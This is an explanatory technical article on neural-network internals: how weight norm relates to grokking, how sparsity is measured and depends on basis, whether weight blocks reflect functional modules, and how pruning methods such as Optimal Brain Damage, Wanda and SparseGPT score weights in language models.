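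Singh and colleagues take this to refute theories that link grokking to a shrinking norm. The experiment does show that a general solution can have a larger norm than the network started with. But the first network had grokked with ordinary training, and its outputs gave the second one information that the training answers alone do not contain. Without distillation, the network trained by Adam without weight decay did not grok within 15,000 steps, although weight decay did produce grokking from the same 30% of the questions. The experiment therefore does not show what drives grokking when no network has already found the solution.

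Changing the penalty gives cleaner evidence. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 and replaced the L2 penalty with a penalty on either the L1 norm or the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). Both produced grokking. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose after memorisation without harming test accuracy. They also prove that, for a broad class of penalties, the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength. The penalty leads to generalisation only if the solution it favours is also the general one.

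Lyle and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention block on a fifth of the questions for up to a million steps. When they periodically rescaled the weights to keep the norm roughly constant, the networks generalised quickly and consistently across random seeds. Networks whose norm could change freely needed strong weight decay to do as well. Lyle and colleagues attribute the difference to the effective learning rate, which stays higher if the weights do not grow.

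They then added LayerNorm, the usual normalisation layer in transformers, and the networks with constant norm stopped generalising. LayerNorm made the inputs to the attention head much larger, so attention concentrated on a few positions and became hard to optimise. The networks generalised again once weight decay also shrank LayerNorm's scale parameters. A high effective learning rate was therefore not enough for generalisation, and the scale of one part of the network mattered more than the total norm.

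Khanh and colleagues list further counterexamples. Golechha (2024) reported that networks trained without weight decay grokked on images of handwritten digits and on film reviews while their weight norm rose. Minegishi and colleagues (2023) found that a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm.

### What the held norm acts through

Khanh and colleagues argue that their intervention reconciles the two sides. They say the norm controls the speed of grokking, but only when it sets the scale of the network's outputs. They also say that no particular norm is necessary, so a network can generalise with a norm above or below the usual value.

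The condition held when they changed the architecture. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by about 15% across training-set sizes. Only the norm of the final matrix, which comes after the last normalisation, stayed nearly constant. Holding any single group of weights above its usual norm at most roughly doubled the time to grok. When they removed LayerNorm, the exponential law returned with a steeper exponent of about 15. The median time to grok rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15.

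The law held only partly for sparse parity, a task in which the network must find the few input bits whose product gives the label. The norm at grokking depended on the amount of training data, and weak decay could cause the same delays as a high norm. Khanh and colleagues suggest that parity has many general solutions with different norms, but they did not test this.

Their table also shows that Lyle and colleagues' explanation, based on the effective learning rate, cannot fully account for the delay in these networks. Grokking took 8,007 steps with the norm held at ρ = 1.15 and a learning rate of 0.008, but 4,077 steps with ρ = 1.00 and a learning rate of 0.001, although the effective learning rate (here the learning rate divided by the norm) was about seven times as high in the first case. The networks have no normalisation layers, so a larger norm also changes what they compute.

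Khanh (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, attributed most of this other effect to the size of the logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. The network multiplies by three weight matrices, so weights 15% larger make the logits about 1.15³ ≈ 1.5 times as large. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct logit is the predicted probability minus 1, so larger logits weaken the training signal for answers that are already right. If the correct answer's logit is 5 higher than that of its only rival, the gradient has size 0.0067, and a lead of 10 shrinks it to 0.000045.

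Khanh tested this by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss, while holding the norm fixed. With p = 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the median time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Returning the logits to their original scale, with the norm still 15% higher, removed 83% of this increase. With p = 97, it removed 89%. Over a grid of norms and divisors, the logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time to grok, and adding the norm accounted for only one or two percentage points more. The divisor barely changed how long the networks took to memorise, so it did not simply speed up all of training.

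Under squared-error loss, this mechanism disappears because the targets fix the size of the outputs. The 15% increase in norm still delayed grokking by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, and Khanh leaves the reason open. Moving weight from the embedding to the output layer while keeping the total norm the same also changed the delay by a factor of up to 2.2.

The reconciliation therefore explains the timing of grokking in small networks without normalisation, though the follow-up attributes it mainly to a property of the outputs instead of the norm. It explains Notsawo and colleagues' results less well. The delay law requires no particular norm, so it is compatible with an L2 norm that rises during generalisation, but it does not explain why an L1 penalty leads to a solution that generalises. A large part of a network's norm can also change without affecting the logits, for example when a neuron is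 rescaled, and Khanh's result gives no reason to expect this part to delay grokking in the same way.

### A norm curve without a known circuit

Researchers who study modular addition know the general solution in advance, so they can check whether the Fourier circuit has formed. An observer who has only the norm curve of a network on a new task can't make that check. A falling curve shows only that the loss no longer supports weights of that size, and the norm also fell in the version of the two-weight model that lost the right rule.

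In an example from Notsawo and colleagues, the weight norm fell and the error on new data dropped abruptly, but the network had not found the correct solution. The task was to recover a list of 100 numbers, only a few of them nonzero, from too few measurements to determine the list uniquely. Training started from large weights, with only weak L2 decay. The large initial values decayed wherever the measurements did not constrain them, leaving the smallest-norm fit, which spreads the signal over many entries. An L1 penalty did recover a sparse list from 30 measurements when five entries were nonzero.

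The total norm also doesn't show which parts of the network are shrinking. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular addition with random labels on 10% of the training examples. The norms of most neurons decayed towards zero, while those of a few, which were nearly pure in a single frequency, grew as accuracy rose. With weak weight decay, the network answered almost all the test questions correctly and also reproduced the random labels. It had learned a general rule and memorised the exceptions, and a single norm combines the weights used for both.

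A more specific norm is a better indicator. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measures only the part of the weights that lies along directions in which small changes leave the training outputs unchanged. At the end of training on modular addition, this measure separated the networks that had grokked from those that had not, with no overlap across nine configurations and three seeds each. In the two-weight model, this part lies along (1, −1) and has length 1.41 at (0, 2) and zero at (1, 1). It falls to zero whether the true rule is x₁ + x₂ or 2x₂, so, like the full weight norm, it indicates a general solution only if the smallest-norm fit is the general one.

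Other signals come from activations. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with matched norms, generalisation immediately followed a fall in the entropy of the network's representations, not an expansion of the norm.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) use a test that does not require knowing the circuit. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At regular points in training, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training questions, and scored it on the held-out ones. During a period when the training loss varied by less than 8%, this layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The hidden layer therefore supported the general solution before the network's own output layer used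 it.

Researchers repeating a run with the same task, architecture and weight decay can use the norm at which earlier runs grokked to predict when the next one will. A new task has no such reference value. Even then, if the norm changes while the training loss stays flat, the weights are changing, which is a good reason to test the network on held-out examples. Only those tests can show whether the new solution is more general than the old one.

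## How is sparsity measured, and what do patterns of zeros show?

The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have an L2 norm of 1, but the first concentrates it in one weight and the second spreads it equally over four. Sparsity measures quantify this difference, though their values depend partly on choices that do not affect the network, such as the axes used to write down the weights.

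### Measures of sparsity

L0 is the number of nonzero weights, which in an ordinary network is nearly all of them. It counts a weight of 0.000001 the same as a weight of 10. The near-zero fraction is the share of weights whose absolute value is below a threshold ε, so it groups very small weights with zeros.

Other measures need no threshold. The Hoyer measure compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm. For N weights,

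Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1).

Hoyer's sparsity measure for N weights is (√N − L1/L2)/(√N − 1). The ratio L1/L2 is 1 when only one weight is nonzero and √N when all weights have the same magnitude, so the measure runs from 1 (sparsest) to 0.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the weights by absolute value from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N. Then

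Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k / L1) · (N − k + ½) / N.

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies in extreme values. For N weights that average zero, it is N·Σw⁴ / (Σw²)². The fourth power makes the largest weights dominate the sum. A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

| Measure | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1 | 1 |
| L1 norm | 1 | 2 |
| L0 | 1 | 4 |
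| Near-zero fraction, ε = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 4 | 1 |

The Gini index of four weights cannot exceed 0.75, because its maximum is 1 − 1/N.

On larger matrices, the measures rise at different rates as more weights become zero. If half the weights are zero and the rest have equal size, Hoyer is 0.29, Gini is 0.5 and kurtosis is 2. If 99% are zero, they are 0.9, 0.99 and 100. Kurtosis therefore changes little until a matrix is already very sparse. A large matrix of random Gaussian numbers has a Hoyer score of 0.20 and a Gini index of 0.41 before any training, so a Gini index of 0.4 in a trained layer is no evidence that training made it sparse.

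Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, several of which come from the study of inequality.

| Criterion | Change to the weights | A good sparsity measure should |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some size from a larger weight to a smaller one without reversing their order | Fall |
| Scaling | Multiply every weight by the same positive number | Stay the same |
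| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every absolute value | Fall |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the whole list | Stay the same |
| Bill Gates | Keep enlarging one weight that is already large | Rise |
| Babies | Append a zero | Rise |

Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Hoyer fails Cloning because the list (0, 1, 3, 5) scores 0.48, but two copies joined into one list score 0.37. This makes the measure awkward for comparing layers of different widths. L1 meets only Rising Tide. Counting zeros fails Robin Hood, because moving 1 from the largest entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) to the second gives (0, 2, 3, 4), which still has one zero.

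Kurtosis fails Robin Hood less obviously. Changing (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the weights more even but raises the kurtosis from 1.969 to 1.976. Hurley and Rickard also found that kurtosis failed Cloning and Babies, but they defined it without the factor N, and it meets both when that factor is included.

### Sparse along which axes?

The matrix with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. It turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½). The L2 norm stays at 1, but every other measure in the first table moves from its sparsest possible value to its least sparse. All the measures except L2 therefore depend on the choice of axes, or basis, used to describe the weights.

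Some parts of a network have a natural basis. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' inputs, applying the ReLU and rotating back generally gives a different result from applying the ReLU directly. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Adjusting the rest of the network generally cannot compensate for this difference, so the number of neurons a weight matrix connects to is a meaningful quantity.

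The architecture of a dense transformer gives its residual stream no such basis. Every component takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. If we rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into all of those matrices, the rotations cancel. *ARO* (2026) states that for this to be exact, the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share the same rotation, and the normalisation must be RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested random rotations on a transformer with 200 million parameters. The loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotations changed it by much less than training from a different random seed did.

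Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found that training favours some axes of the residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had values far larger than the rest. The kurtosis of the activations was well above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. Replacing the normalisation layer with RMSNorm did not remove the effect, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well. This left Adam as the most likely cause, since it scales the step for each weight separately.

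Later experiments support this explanation. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a 12-million-parameter language model that developed the unusual coordinates under Adam but had no preferred basis when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the starting point changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size, while gradient descent found the same matrix to within rounding error. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs did not change Adam's result. On average, no basis gave better results than another, so Adam's dependence on the basis changes the solution without improving it.

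The preference for the original axes is real but weak. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs, but well below that of the best rotation the researchers could find. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. A preference as small as the one de Varda and colleagues measured could be hard to detect in that comparison.

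In practice, the choice of axes affects how sparse a circuit looks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They mean-ablated everything outside a candidate circuit and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Circuits made of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the blocks' outputs, although the outputs are a linear function of the neurons.

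These results show which zeros in a weight matrix are informative. Suppose each row holds the weights from the residual stream into one neuron. Rotating the stream's axes can change the number of zeros within a row, but it cannot change whether the whole row is zero. The product of a matrix that writes to the stream and one that reads from it also doesn't depend on the axes, as with the virtual weights between pairs of tokens in a one-layer transformer.

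In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. Rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros and break this constraint. Activations in the stream are still rarely exactly zero, so they measure activation sparsity with kurtosis.

### Choosing a threshold

An absolute threshold, such as 0.01, is the easiest to apply but also the most easily distorted by rescaling the weights. A threshold of 0.1 marks no weight as near zero in a ReLU neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0.5. In a rescaled copy with incoming weights (30, 40) and outgoing weight 0.05, which computes the same function, it marks one weight out of three. Deleting that weight would remove the neuron's entire effect on the output. Hurley and Rickard consider it undesirable that the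 result depends so heavily on the threshold ε, though they also regard exact L0 as useless when the data are noisy.

A relative threshold scales with the spread of the weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, count a weight as near zero if its absolute value is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the absolute values in its matrix. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change which weights count as near zero, but rescaling one neuron's weights can.

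A relative threshold is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a matrix has 100 weights of absolute value 1. The standard deviation of the absolute values is zero, so none of the weights count as near zero. If we change one weight to 200, the standard deviation becomes 19.8 and the threshold 1.98. The other 99 weights now count as near zero, although they are no less important than before.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues also tested the weights below their threshold. Their recurrent networks, which carry activations from one time step to the next, follow Dale's principle from neuroscience, which says that all of a neuron's outgoing weights have the same sign. They trained these networks and several others on 20 cognitive tasks, such as remembering a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two signals, then set every weight below the threshold to zero and ran the networks again. Average performance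 hardly changed for any network, though some of the other networks that follow Dale's principle did slightly worse on individual tasks.

The check shows that the network can do without all the small weights at once, which is stronger than showing that it can do without each one alone. It does not show that the remaining weights matter, because the network might also have passed the check with a higher threshold.

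A high fraction of near-zero weights does not show that training found a solution that uses few weights. Wang and colleagues' networks pass each recurrent weight through a ReLU before applying the sign, so about half of the weights are exactly zero at the start. By their measure, about 52% of the weights in such a matrix are near zero before training, compared with about 5% in an ordinary Gaussian matrix. Weights that the ReLU sets to zero also receive no gradient, so they stay at zero during training. As a control, they added an L1 penalty to an ordinary recurrent network. A large enough penalty produced a similar near-zero fraction on the cognitive tasks, but the network was unstable when it learned many tasks together and did worse when it learned them in sequence.

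A researcher can also use the loss to choose the threshold, raising the threshold and deleting the weights below it until the loss has risen by an agreed amount. The result then depends on the data and the agreed amount, but not on a guess about which weight sizes are negligible.

### Zeros in whole units

The measures above all give the same value however we shuffle the weights, a property Hurley and Rickard require of any sparsity measure. This is a serious limitation for networks, because the positions of the zeros determine what we can remove. Suppose each row of a matrix holds one neuron's input weights. The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) have the same L0, Hoyer and Gini values, but only the first leaves a neuron without inputs.

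A neuron is removable if all its outgoing weights are zero, or if all its incoming weights are zero, in which case its output is a constant that the next layer's biases can absorb. An attention head is removable if the matrix that writes its output is zero, and an MLP block or a whole layer is removable if it adds nothing to the residual stream. Randomly scattered zeros almost never produce such units. If 90% of the weights in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix are zero at random positions, the chance that a given row is entirely zero is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. If the same number of zeros fill whole rows, 900 neurons can be removed. Scattered zeros also take more bits to describe, because a description has to record their individual positions.

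Group penalties push all the weights in a group toward zero together, which can remove whole units. The usual version sums the L2 norms of the groups, which might be the rows of a weight matrix. This sum is 5 for the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0) and 7 for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), whereas the L1 norm is 7 for both. The soft-thresholding step shortens each group's vector by λ, or sets it to zero if its length is less than λ. With λ = 0.1, a row (3, 0.05) becomes about (2.9, 0.048), whereas an L1 penalty would make it (2.9, 0). The group penalty keeps the tiny weight because the rest of its row is large. Which units it removes also depends on how each neuron's scale is split between incoming and outgoing weights, as with the rescaled copies of the spiral-classifying network.

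Low rank is a form of sparsity that does not depend on the choice of axes. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is their L0 count. The nuclear norm is their L1 norm, and the Frobenius norm is their L2 norm.

A 4 by 4 matrix in which every entry is ¼ has no zeros, but its singular values are (1, 0, 0, 0). It therefore has rank 1, and we can write it as a column times a row, with 8 numbers instead of 16. A 4 by 4 matrix with ½ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same Frobenius norm, 1. It has 12 zeros, but its singular values are (½, ½, ½, ½), so it has full rank.

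Rank is a good measure of sparsity for attention heads, because only products such as W_QᵀW_K matter and the axes inside the head are arbitrary. Here too, the architecture can cause the sparsity, whatever the head has learned. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions and the queries have 64, the product has at most 64 nonzero singular values out of 768.

### Removing units from language models

Language models rarely contain units that are exactly zero, so researchers remove units that score low on some criterion and measure the damage. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, did this to ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, removing from 10% to 90% of each. They fitted the results with the law

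score = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α,

where r is the share removed, α sets how fast performance falls, and P₀ is a correction for each setting. The table gives the share of the original score that the fitted laws predict for three methods. The last column gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation that the law explains.

| Method | What it removes | 30% removed | 50% removed | Adjusted R² |
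|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 103% | 88% | 0.90 |
| SliceGPT | Rows and columns (width) | 72% | 63% | 0.70 |
| LaCo | Layers, by merging them (depth) | 52% | 49% | 0.20 |

The 103% figure is an artefact of fitting a smooth curve to performance that stays level and then drops. The law fits depth pruning poorly, which Sengupta and colleagues attribute to the method, because LaCo's plan for merging layers changes abruptly as r grows. Even so, removing the same number of weights reduces performance much less when they are scattered than when they form whole units. A layer with many dispensable weights can still do something that the rest of the network does not.

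The models had no obvious set of unused units. Larger models stayed competitive with up to 30% or 40% of units removed, but LLaMA-3.2-3B lost much of its performance before 20%. Beyond 70% to 80%, all of them approached random guessing. The law also held for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its parts. After further training on a small amount of text, the exponent for language modelling fell from 0.73 to 0.47. The remaining weights can therefore partly compensate for the missing ones, and damage measured straight after removal overstates how irreplaceable a unit is.

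Sengupta and colleagues also conclude that reasoning survives pruning better than question answering, with exponents of 0.22 for reasoning and 2.42 for question answering. Part of this difference may come from the test format. The reasoning tests are multiple choice with two to four options, so guessing would score about 35% on average. LLaMA-7B starts at 64%, and with 90% of the model removed the law predicts 37%, which is barely better than guessing. The question-answering test, CoQA, asks for written answers, so its scores can fall almost to zero. In the mixture-of-experts model, the exponent was 3.53 for CoQA and 0.52 for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of question answering.

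When pruning reduces width, the unit to remove again depends on the choice of axes, because the stream's own coordinates are nearly arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that structured pruning therefore rotates the stream onto the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most, and chooses which of these to remove. The deleted directions are almost unused on the data from which the components were computed, but they don't correspond to any particular set of small weights in the original matrices.

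### Patterns that appear after reordering

Zeros can also divide a network into modules, which are groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few outside it. The order in which the neurons are stored can hide this pattern. Suppose four neurons feed four others, and odd-numbered neurons connect only to odd-numbered ones and even-numbered neurons only to even-numbered ones. The zero and nonzero weights in the matrix then alternate like the squares of a chessboard. If we reorder the neurons in both layers as 1, 3, 2, 4, the same nonzero weights form two 2 by 2 blocks. Reordering doesn't change the network's function, the norms or any of the sparsity measures.

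*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training, a method that makes such blocks visible. It gives each neuron a position in space and multiplies the L1 penalty on each weight by the length of the connection. It also occasionally swaps two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, if this shortens the connections and so lowers the penalty. Swaps leave the network's function unchanged and can remove long connections that gradient descent alone often gets stuck with.

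When one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and another only on x₁ and x₃, the trained network split into two unconnected parts. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. Errors on two of the three formulas rose about eightfold and elevenfold, though the errors on all three were still small.

For addition modulo 59, the method produced a network with three branches. When Liu and colleagues removed one branch at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the branch. Each branch was therefore necessary, and none handled a separate part of the task. They compare the branches to voters whose combined answer corrects individual errors. This comparison is consistent with a Fourier circuit's use of several frequencies.

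*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) combines this idea with algorithms that search for circuits. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning and adds methods to find the modules and work out what they do. Working out what they do is necessary because a group of neurons with few connections to the rest of the network may not perform a separate part of the computation.

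### Do blocks correspond to functions?

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this by building a network with two blocks of 100 recurrent neurons. Each block received an image of a different digit, and the network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd, both even, or one of each. The blocks need to share only whether their digits are odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the blocks that the network could use. They summarised the structure with a modularity score Q, which here equals ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p) and cannot exceed 0.5.

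They then used three methods to measure whether each group specialised in its own digit: retraining a small output layer, searching for the weights needed to recognise each digit, and correlating the group's activity across images. At Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between the groups exist, the groups showed little or no specialisation. Two of the three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the connections left. The third rose gradually from the start but stayed low until Q was about 0.4. A weight matrix with two clear blocks can therefore belong to a network in which both blocks handle both digits.

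The block pattern that Wang and colleagues found is better supported. They trained a network to choose the stronger of two signals and sorted its neurons by which signal each one responded to. The weights formed blocks, with mostly positive connections within each group and mostly negative ones between groups. An ordinary recurrent network showed no such pattern. Because the neurons were sorted by their activity and not by their weights, the blocks are evidence that the structure follows the function. A more direct test would be to remove one group and check whether only the matching choice gets worse.

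A network can also have separate functions without visible blocks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations, in which removing one part damages one task but spares another, and removing a second part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and tried to separate two that share no computation, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives their separation score, which rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage.

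| Parts that Saha and colleagues removed | Network with softplus neurons | Network with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by their activity on each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons, after a learned reordering | – | 0.08 |
| Directions, after a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions, after a learned linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh maps each value to between −1 and 1. Both act on each neuron separately, so both networks have a natural basis, but the tanh network did not divide its tasks along it. No reordering of its neurons would have revealed the two functions in a picture of the weights. A rotation did reveal them, but it came from training on the two tasks, so the researchers had to know which functions to look for. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues judged the separation mainly by which inputs were close together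 in each subspace, which is weaker evidence than removing the subspace and seeing how the output changes.

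## Are the largest weights the ones that matter, and can the smallest be ignored?

A weight affects a network only through its product with an activation. A weight of 0.01 on an activation of typical size 500 adds 5 to the next unit's total, while a weight of 1 on an activation of 0.1 adds 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights first, so it would delete the 0.01 weight before the other, even though it contributes 50 times as much. Better pruning scores also account for the activations or the loss.

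### The curvature of the loss

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the saliencies of all the weights together, for about the cost of computing a gradient, instead of deleting each weight in turn. If each weight i changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training has converged, so the slopes are zero, and that the loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms vanish. They also assumed that weights do not interact, which removes the sum over pairs. Deleting a weight w means δ = −w, so what remains for each weight is

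saliency = ½·h·w².

For a weight that multiplies an activation x, h is the average over the data of k·x², where k is the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's total input. The saliency is therefore half the average of k·(w·x)². If k = 1, the small weight in the opening example has a saliency of 12.5 and the large one 0.005. In the two-weight network, w₂ = 5 has a saliency of zero because x₂ is always 0. Rescaling a ReLU neuron does not change the saliencies of its weights, because the factor c² in w² cancels the factor 1/c² in h.

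Le Cun and colleagues tested the estimate on a network with 2,578 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, and was too low after that. With retraining, the network performed almost as well after losing 60% of its weights.

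### When the assumptions fail

Because weights interact, the sum of their saliencies can underestimate or overestimate how much the loss rises when they are deleted together. Suppose a linear unit fits its data perfectly by adding two inputs that are always equal, each with weight 1. Each input has a mean square of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Deleting either weight raises the loss by 0.5, so the saliencies sum to 1, but deleting both raises the loss by 2. If the weights are 1 and −1 instead, each still has a saliency of 0.5, but deleting both leaves the loss unchanged.

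Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, kept the interaction terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. The estimated increase in error from deleting a weight w becomes ½·w²/[H⁻¹], where [H⁻¹] is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. If the two inputs above have a correlation of 0.9, deleting one weight raises the error by 0.095 instead of 0.5, because adjusting the other weight makes up for most of the loss. In tests on a small network trained on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time. Hassibi and Stork argued that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights because small weights can be necessary for a low error.

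The quadratic assumption fails when a network is very confident. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and two weights each add 10 to the correct token's lead. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), which is almost flat at a lead of 20. Deleting one weight leaves a loss of 0.00005, but deleting both leaves 0.69. The second-order formula predicts 0.0000004 for deleting both, even with the interaction term. Either weight alone is enough to keep the loss low, but the curvature at the current weights doesn't reflect this redundancy.

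### Scores for large language models

Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced a score called Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). It needs less computation, requiring only one run of the model on a small sample of calibration text. The score for a weight w is |w|·‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the L2 norm of all the values that the weight's input activation took on that sample.

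The square of this score is the total squared change in the receiving unit's input when the weight is removed. Apart from a constant factor, it is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency without k. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same unit, which share the same k on any one input, so omitting k does less harm than it would in a comparison across units. But because Wanda deletes the same share of every unit's weights, it cannot show that one unit needs more of them than another. SparseGPT adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon to one layer at a time, adjusting the remaining weights to preserve the layer's outputs on the calibration text.

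All of these scores depend on the inputs in the sample. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) calibrated on 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about half a million tokens. An activation that is nonzero only once in a million tokens would be missing from more than half of such samples, and Wanda would then give the weights that multiply it a score of zero, however large they are. For models that reason in writing before they answer, *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) compares calibration on web text, on maths or coding problems alone, and on those problems with the model's own reasoning.

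### How much of a language model can go

Kong and colleagues pruned models with up to 405 billion parameters without retraining. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the intact model's perplexity of 5.84 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely tokens. The benchmark score is the average of six multiple-choice tests. Whisper, their variant of SparseGPT, is designed to preserve the differences between a layer's outputs on different inputs.

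| Method | Perplexity, 50% removed | Benchmark score, 50% removed | Perplexity, 65% removed | Benchmark score, 65% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 5.84 | 61.5 | 5.84 | 61.5 |
| Magnitude | 150.9 | 38.7 | 34,000 | 33.2 |
| Wanda | 8.76 | 50.8 | 36.48 | 32.4 |
| SparseGPT | 7.80 | 53.2 | 14.51 | 39.0 |
| Whisper | 7.64 | 53.5 | 13.07 | 39.4 |

Removing half of the weights does moderate damage if the pruning score accounts for activations and more damage if it uses size alone, though the gap varies between models. Magnitude pruning at 50% raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B from 4.57 to 6.37, but it raised that of Llama 3.1 405B from 1.34 to 40.27. SparseGPT, which accounts for activations, raised the latter to 2.59. Even activation-based scores do worse on some neurons. Kong and colleagues designed their method around neurons that respond very differently to similar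 inputs, which are unusually hard to prune although their weights and activations need not be large.

Much higher sparsity is possible if the model can adapt between deletions. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed 90% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B in 32 stages and trained a small set of adjustments after each stage. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 20.98, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60% to 39%. Four one-shot methods, which make all their deletions at once without retraining, left accuracy at about 32%. At 70% sparsity, the gradual method kept accuracy at 49%.

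Their controls show how strongly the weights interact. Deleting 90% of the weights in a single step, with the same amount of training, gave a perplexity of 34.17. Deleting them in 32 stages without any adaptation gave 463. Scoring weights by magnitude alone also did worse than the full method on LLaMA-3.2-3B, with a perplexity of 58.04 against 36.01.

Their full score multiplies the weight by the average absolute value of its gradient over small batches. Averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value did worse than magnitude alone at 50% sparsity. This would be expected if the network had converged, as Optimal Brain Damage assumes, because gradients from different batches largely cancel near a minimum.

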